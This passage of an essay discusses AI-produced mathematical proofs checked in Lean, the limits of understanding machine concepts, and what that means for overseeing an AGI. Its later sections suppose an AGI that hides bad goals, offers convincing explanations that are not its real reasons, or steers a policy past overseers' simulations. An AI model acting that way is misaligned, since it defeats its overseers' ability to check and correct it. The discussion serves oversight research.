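Others separate checking a proof from understanding it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in Japan Today's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, said that he did not understand the proof yet, but that the computer checks proofs much more strictly than he does, so he will very probably accept one that passes once he has worked through it. Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Institute, called the announcement historic and expected the journey to real understanding to be "long and difficult".

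A theorem can also be useful before anyone understands its proof. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these now hold without the "if". They require only that the hypothesis is true, so the Lean check is enough to establish them.

Making intelligibility part of the definition creates another problem. If Thorne or someone else explains the proof in 2027, it would be strange to say that the Riemann hypothesis was unproved until then, even though every step had been public since November 2026. O'Neil's definition of proof had the same difficulty in 2012. It seems better to say that the hypothesis is proved and that mathematicians still lack most of what they hoped to learn from a proof. De Toffoli and Duede could accept nearly all of this, since they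 call a Lean formalization a genuine and important contribution. They would still refuse to call the problem solved, but that disagreement is largely about the meaning of "solved".

Their other argument, which does not depend on the word, is that mathematics is not only about solving problems, because mathematicians also develop concepts, connect different areas and teach. Tao has a similar but more specific worry. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that an AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could contaminate the problem "as a source of further advances". Engineers can already simulate fluids well, so the answer has little direct use. The problem was valuable mainly because people who worked on it had to invent new methods. If AI supplies an answer without a usable method, the reward for inventing one mostly disappears.

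So far the evidence on this is mixed. Alpöge and his colleagues later proved the harder versions without an outside force, and one of their papers is readable, so the September announcement did not stop work on the subject. But they relied heavily on AI. In *Math 2.0*, a lecture from October, Tao (2026) blamed an excessive emphasis on solving open problems automatically, and proposed instead using AI to support the mathematical community and its understanding.

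### The Leiden Declaration

In June 2026, before most of these results, an interdisciplinary group published guidelines called the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. Among other things, the group asked mathematicians and companies to "adhere to principles of open science" and to "affirm the humanity of authorship". According to De Toffoli and Duede, many people think AI companies have ignored the guidelines.

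The Riemann release only partly meets the norm of openness. Anyone can download the code and check it, which is more than most journals require. But Alpöge used an internal model, so outsiders cannot repeat the search that found the proof, and it is hard to tell how much of the success was due to him rather than the model. OpenAI's papers raise the same problem, though humans contributed less to them.

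The norm about authorship is more difficult. If it means a person must take responsibility for a paper, the HRT authors met it, since they disclosed their use of AI and wrote the final argument themselves. Alpöge put his name to the Riemann proof, but he says he could not keep up with Claude near the end. Calegari reads this as a claim to have discovered the proof rather than to traditional credit. Harvey doubts that anyone will take human authorship of research papers seriously for much longer, for the same reason that universities no longer accept written assignments from undergraduates. If he is right, very few new theorems will soon meet the norm.

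### The reverse of Mochizuki's problem

Mochizuki says he fully understands his argument and has been explaining it since 2012, but no machine has checked it and most experts do not believe it. Nearly everyone believes the theorem in the Riemann proof, even though its author cannot fully explain the proof.

The second situation is much better for a reader who wants to learn something. Somebody who gets stuck in the Riemann code knows that the step is valid, whereas a number theorist who gets stuck on Corollary 3.12 cannot know whether the fault lies with them or with the proof, and may spend a year on an argument that does not work. The Lean check therefore prevented the vicious circle that Mochizuki complained of, in which nobody will study a proof they do not already trust.

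It is less clear whom to ask for help. Mochizuki and Hoshi have answered questions about IUT for years, though their answers did not satisfy Scholze or Project LANA. Alpöge can explain the parts he guided, but a reader may do better to question Claude about the later steps, as Harvey questioned Fable. Claude's explanations could be wrong, but the reader could compare them with code that Lean has accepted, which Harvey could not do.

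## Are these cases a precedent for concepts developed by an AGI?

A mathematician who can't follow the Riemann proof can still be sure that Lean has checked it. People who oversee an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human abilities, may have to follow its reasoning without such a check. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that the new model GPT-6 Astra could qualify as an AGI, although developers still don't know exactly how their models think.

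The abc dispute seems to count against the hope that people could look inside an AGI, recognize the concepts it uses and see what it is planning. Number theorists still cannot agree on what Mochizuki's concepts achieve, so people may have little chance of following a machine that reasons better than any of them.

### Reading a learned model of the world

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, studies this problem for AGI that learns as people do. In Byrnes's picture of the brain, summarized in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a learning subsystem that includes the cortex builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. A steering subsystem, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies basic drives such as hunger. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would write the learning algorithm and a reward function to replace the drives,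 but the AGI would learn its world-model itself.

That model would be a huge collection of unlabelled connections. One entry might become active whenever the system sees, hears or reads about a dog, but it wouldn't be labelled "dog". Byrnes thinks an AGI with the wrong reward function would end up callously indifferent to human welfare, so its programmers would want to notice this in its thoughts before it acted. In *BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, he said we really want to "understand what the AGI is thinking".

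Byrnes supports research on this but warns against relying on it. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, gives four reasons:

- People may never understand some entries. A charismatic salesperson, for example, has thousands of learned habits that are hard to put into words.
- There would be millions of entries. If each took an hour to understand, a million of them would keep 500 people busy for a year.
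- The AGI would go on learning, so its model and its desires would change while people were studying them.
- Pausing the AGI to study it would take time, and a less careful company could let its own system run at full speed.

The history of mathematics is relevant mainly to the first of these. It also gives some reason to think the number of entries is manageable, since about a hundred people divided the classification of finite simple groups among themselves. But theorems stay true while people check them, whereas an AGI's world-model would keep changing.

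### The argument from precedent

The argument that mathematics gives us reason to worry can be set out as follows:

1. Once an AGI that learns as people do is better than human experts, it will form concepts that no person has.
2. A concept can fail to pass from one human expert to another, even after years of effort.
3. It is at least as hard to pass a concept from an AGI to a person.
4. People who lack a concept cannot recognize it in a world-model or check reasoning that uses it.
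5. So people may be unable to recognize or check what an AGI is thinking.

The conclusion is only that this may happen, so it is hard to deny. Its practical importance depends on how often it would happen. If an AGI used a strange concept now and then, people could still follow most of its plans.

The best evidence about new concepts comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that the activity of its neural network accurately predicts many human chess concepts, although the program had never seen a human game. A machine that learns alone can therefore rediscover much of what people know about chess.

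AlphaZero may also learn things human players do not know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, fed its network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. As a rough proxy for the number of concepts, they counted the independent directions in which the network's activity varied. In one late layer they found 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, a difference of about 5% that did not appear in the positions themselves.

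Language models form concepts of their own too. The company Guide Labs trained its model Steerling-8B on about 33,000 chosen concepts, and the model learned about 100,000 more by itself. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes how the company labels a learned concept by finding the words most closely connected to it. This works only when the words share a theme that people already recognize, such as British spelling. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new word.

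However, new concepts may often be combinations of old ones. For example, number theorists already knew about theta lifts and derivatives before the Riemann proof used one in place of the other. Byrnes would expect more radical novelty from a brain-like AGI than from language models. Early in 2026 he argued that language models learn mainly by imitation and cannot really work out things people don't already know, as human societies can. The proofs of that autumn make this contrast hard to maintain, at least in mathematics.

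### A missing concept or a missing reason?

Most of the failures in mathematics had little to do with concepts. The classification was too long for one person to read, and the Pythagorean triples proof contained too much computation. The concepts in Thurston's geometry and in Scholze and Clausen's condensed mathematics were unfamiliar, but other people learned to use them after a lot of teaching.

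IUT may be a better example of a concept that experts cannot pass on. A few people around Mochizuki say they understand it, and most other specialists say they do not. But we would see the same split if the small group had overlooked a mistake, in which case there would be no concept at the disputed step for outsiders to learn.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. This definition helps because it does not depend on anyone's feeling of understanding. They test for a concept by passing it on and checking whether the recipient gets better at the task. For example, someone who has learned what a beak is can use it to identify birds.

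Parts of IUT seem to pass this test. After Hoshi's lessons, the members of Project LANA can state precisely where they are stuck. They lack a reason for the step to Corollary 3.12. People who had missed the concepts altogether would probably struggle to do this, which suggests that the members are missing a reason rather than a concept, although some further idea might still supply the reason.

IUT is therefore weak evidence that good concepts fail to pass between experts, but much better evidence that outsiders can take more than a decade to tell a deep idea from a mistake. An overseer who found an unintelligible step in an AGI's plan would have the same difficulty. Number theorists could wait and not rely on Mochizuki's theorem, and the overseer could also reject any plan that nobody understood. But that would mean giving up some of the AGI's best ideas, and a competitor might be less cautious.

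### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues also tried to teach people some of AlphaZero's concepts. They had to find the concepts first, without knowing what they were looking for:

1. They chose positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. AlphaZero plans by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others it had rejected, and looked for a way to weight the network's activity that would score the preferred one higher. Suppose that two units of the network read 3 and 1 in the preferred continuation, and 1 and 2 in a rejected one. Counting only the first unit gives scores of 3 and 1, which fits. Counting only the second gives 1 and 2, which does not. Each weighting that fitted was a candidate concept, and the method favoured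 weightings that used few units.
3. They collected other positions that fitted the same weighting and used some of them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They wanted concepts that this version did not already know, and that helped it with positions it had not seen. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than the same number of patterns from human games. This eliminated another 27.1% of those left.

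At these rates, about 17 candidates in every 1,000 survive. The researchers taught 13 concepts to four of the world's best players. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or said which one a puzzle illustrated.

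| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. The scores improved for eight of the concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. Moving the pawn weakens the position of Black's king, so White can sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

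These results show that people can probably learn some concepts from a machine that is better than they are. They don't show how many, because the researchers had already discarded any candidate concept they could not teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero. Many of the discarded candidates were probably not real concepts, since some weightings fit only a single position, but others may have been too difficult to teach.

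The sample was also tiny, and no other group of players studied ordinary AlphaZero moves for comparison. The authors acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for odd moves, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players. But the scores may understate what the players learned. According to the preprint, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

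Learning to use a concept is also different from recognizing it in someone else's thinking. The players learned to make better moves but had no definition of the concepts, and the researchers say that their descriptions may not fully capture them. An overseer would want to know when an AGI was using a concept and what it was likely to do as a result. The weightings could help show when a concept was in use, because people can use them to detect it even if nobody has a name for it.

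Unlike the grandmasters, who could not ask AlphaZero questions, Harvey could question Claude as it explained OpenAI's multiplication paper to him, but after two weeks he still understood little of the paper. Nobody tested him before and after, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that people can learn only so fast, even from a machine that will answer any number of questions.

Harvey was also learning the contents of a paper, not what happened inside the model that wrote it. As far as he knows, nobody at the company understands how that model works.

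### Explaining a theorem and explaining a system

In mathematics, people can use Lean to check reasoning they don't understand, as they did for the Riemann proof. Chess players can do a rougher check of a strange plan by playing it and seeing who wins.

Nobody has a similar test for most concepts about people, plans or values. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Yoshua Bengio describes a related difficulty, which he credits to Paul Christiano and collaborators. We can train a model to answer a question by giving it examples with the right answers, but if the question is about a cause that nobody observes directly, we may have no such examples. For instance, people can record whether a patient recovered but cannot directly observe whether an AI was trying to mislead the doctor.

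Mochizuki also wants other mathematicians to understand his work. He may explain IUT badly, but he gains nothing by hiding what it means. An AGI with bad goals might have good reason to hide them, so its overseers could not treat a clear explanation as a sign of honesty.

In other ways, an AI is much easier to learn from than Mochizuki, because it can explain the same idea to thousands of people at once and rewrite the explanation whenever one of them gets stuck.

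Researchers can also experiment on a machine in ways they could not on Mochizuki. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues adjusted AlphaZero's activity to strengthen known chess concepts. This could make the program better at puzzles about the same concept, which is evidence that it uses the concept to choose moves.

Such tests matter because an explanation can be convincing without describing what the system does. Saliency methods, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. Guide Labs' *Interpretable Intelligence* shows the results of applying 15 methods for explaining image recognition to a network whose last layer consisted of random numbers. The network could no longer recognize objects properly, but popular methods still gave explanations that looked plausible to people.

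Harvey did not face this problem in the same form. If Claude explained the multiplication algorithm correctly, it didn't matter whether the explanation matched Claude's own reasoning. Harvey could check the explanation against the paper, and against a Lean proof if someone wrote one. But an overseer who asks an AGI why it prefers a plan is asking about the AGI's own reasoning. The AGI could give a sensible explanation, even one that justifies the plan, that isn't its real reason.

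### What would play the part of Lean?

Suppose that an AGI manages a reservoir with room for 100 units of water. It proposes to open the gates each morning if the level is above 80 and otherwise keep them shut, and it claims that this policy is safe. If no day brings more than 10 units of water and the open gates release 12, we can prove that a reservoir starting at 90 or below will never end a day above 90:

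- If the level is 80 or less, the gates stay shut and the level rises by at most 10, so it ends the day at 90 or less.
- If the level is between 80 and 90, the gates open and the level falls by at least 2, so it ends the day at 88 or less.

Lean could check this proof instantly. The AGI might have chosen the number 80 using ideas about the weather that no person has, but nobody would need to understand those ideas to check the proof.

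However, the proof does not show that the policy is safe. A storm that brings 25 units to a reservoir at 90 would raise it to 103, even with the gates open. Releasing 12 units a day might also flood a village downstream. People can add such conditions to the statement once they think of them, but they may not think of them all. Mathematicians agree on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody has proved it. Even for his multiplication problem, Harvey wanted an expert to check the definitions and the main statement before he would rely on a Lean proof, but nobody has a complete definition of "safe" for an expert to check.

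Valentin Forch suggested another approach in a forum comment. Once people have mapped an AGI's world-model, they could simulate a policy inside it and see whether anything terrible happens. They would look for mass deaths, many more deaths than they would expect from ordinary human behaviour, and strange side effects far from the policy's goal. People can recognize many disasters when they see them, so this does not require a complete definition of safety.

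It also reduces the problem of unfamiliar concepts. To use the simulation, people would only need to understand the parts of the model that represent outcomes, such as a flood or a death, and not every idea behind the policy. AlphaZero's rediscovery of human chess concepts gives some reason to hope that an AGI would represent outcomes in a way people could find. But people would have to be sure they had found the right parts. If they mistook the part that represents reported deaths for the part that represents all deaths, a policy that caused deaths but kept them from being reported would look safe.

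A simulation would still be much weaker than a proof. Lean's kernel checks every step, while a simulation covers only the cases that somebody runs. If a policy causes a disaster in one run out of 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of 1,000 runs will show it. If the AGI underestimates heavy rain, its simulated reservoir may never overflow.

Lean users guard against a faulty checker by running a second, independently written one. Hydrologists could similarly test the reservoir policy in their own model of the river. People would have much more trouble building a model good enough to catch the AGI's mistakes in a policy that affects a whole economy.
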